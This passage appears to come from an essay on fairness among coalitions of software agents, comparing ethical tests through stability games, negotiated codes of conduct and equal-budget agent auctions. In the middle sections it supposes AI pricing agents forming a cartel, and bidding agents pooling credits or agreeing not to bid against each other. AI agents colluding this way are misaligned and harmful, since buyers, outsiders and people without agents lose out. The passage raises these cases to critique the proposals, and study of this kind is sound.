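Under some tests, a game may have no stable outcome. Boissier and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 wants to be with agent 2, but agent 2 wants to be alone. If both are altruists and apart, 2 joins 1 to please it. Once they are together, 1 leaves to please 2, and the cycle can repeat forever. The liberty test also leaves this game without a stable outcome, because each agent is free to make a move that harms only itself. A hedonically stable outcome always exists, and in this game both arrangements qualify, including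 the one in which 2 is stuck with 1, since 2 cannot leave without making 1 worse off.

The example of the three engineers shows what these rules would mean for an outsider. If the engineers always share equally, each prefers a pair to a group of three, and a group of three to being alone.

| Value held by all three engineers | A and B work, C is left out | All three work |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | stable | unstable |
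| Altruism | stable | unstable |
| Hedonism | stable | stable |

A and B would not admit C under any of these values, because their shares would fall from 45 to 33.3 each. Under liberty and altruism, even an existing group of three would not last, because any member could leave to let the other two earn 45 each, and an altruist would. Under hedonism, C would keep its place in an existing group of three but could not join if it started outside. A rule against harm that measures harm from the present arrangement protects existing members. It also forbids A and B to raise the total from 90 to 100 by admitting C, unless they can divide the total differently.

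### Agreements between agents

In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), Nallur and Collier proposed that agents work out fair terms themselves by negotiating a code of conduct. The agents would play a series of different games, recognise one another from game to game and simulate the consequences of their actions. Any agent could propose a rule for the others to accept or reject, and a rule that lasted through repeated games would become part of the code. Nallur and Collier cite Gauthier for the idea that rational agents can agree to limit themselves. They describe a design but report no results.

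The proposal has the same weakness as any contract that leaves out some of the people it affects. Nallur and Collier say a rule can last only if it benefits the players and they can detect and punish anyone who breaks it. A lasting cartel meets both conditions. Three pricing agents could agree to supply 2 units each and call it their code of conduct, and the procedure would give their buyers no vote. Negotiating strength also affects the outcome, so the dairy's agent could probably get a better code than a farm's agent could.

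*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, suggests a way to make the bargaining more equal. Every user's agent would get the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources in an auction with equal budgets. The result is fair by his envy test if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. If two users each start with 100 credits and one user's agent buys a fast time slot for 60, the outcome passes if that user prefers the slot and 40 credits to 100 credits, and the other user doesn't.

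Such an outcome isn't always possible. If there is only one slot and the credits can buy nothing else, the user who doesn't get the slot will envy the one who does, whatever the price. When agents can divide the resources finely, economists have shown that under fairly standard conditions there are prices at which no one envies anyone else, because everyone could have afforded what the others bought.

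Equal budgets protect users from each other but not from coalitions. Two agents with 100 credits each can pool them and outbid a third for anything it needs. They can also agree not to bid against each other, so that both buy cheaply and save credits for later. Tomašev and colleagues point out that more capable agents may bid better with the same budget, and that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other protection. Without an agent to represent them, these people are in a similar position to those Gauthier's critics worried about, who are left unprotected because they have nothing to offer.

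### The verdicts side by side

| Test | A and B leave out C | Sellers' cartel | Farms' price floor | Climate club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Wrong if all three could have worked | Wrong, unless the sellers are much poorer than the buyers | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| No harm to outsiders | Acceptable compared with no work, wrong compared with an equal split | Wrong compared with competing sellers | Wrong compared with the dairy's earlier profit, acceptable compared with competing dairies | Acceptable for most outsiders compared with no club, wrong compared with a club without tariffs |
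| Scanlon's reasonable rejection | Wrong if including C would cost A and B nothing | Wrong as a general practice | Acceptable | Acceptable if members help poor countries to join |
| Veil of ignorance | Wrong | Wrong if buyers are behind the veil too | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Gauthier's contract | Acceptable | Wrong if we judge each member separately | Doubtful under the proviso, acceptable under his bargaining rule | Acceptable |
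| Universalisation | Wrong | Acceptable if only sellers count, wrong if buyers do | Acceptable | Acceptable, except to countries that gain little from the cuts |
| Contribution | No verdict on whether to admit C, but an equal share if C is in | Wrong if buyers count as players | Acceptable up to half of the total | Acceptable |
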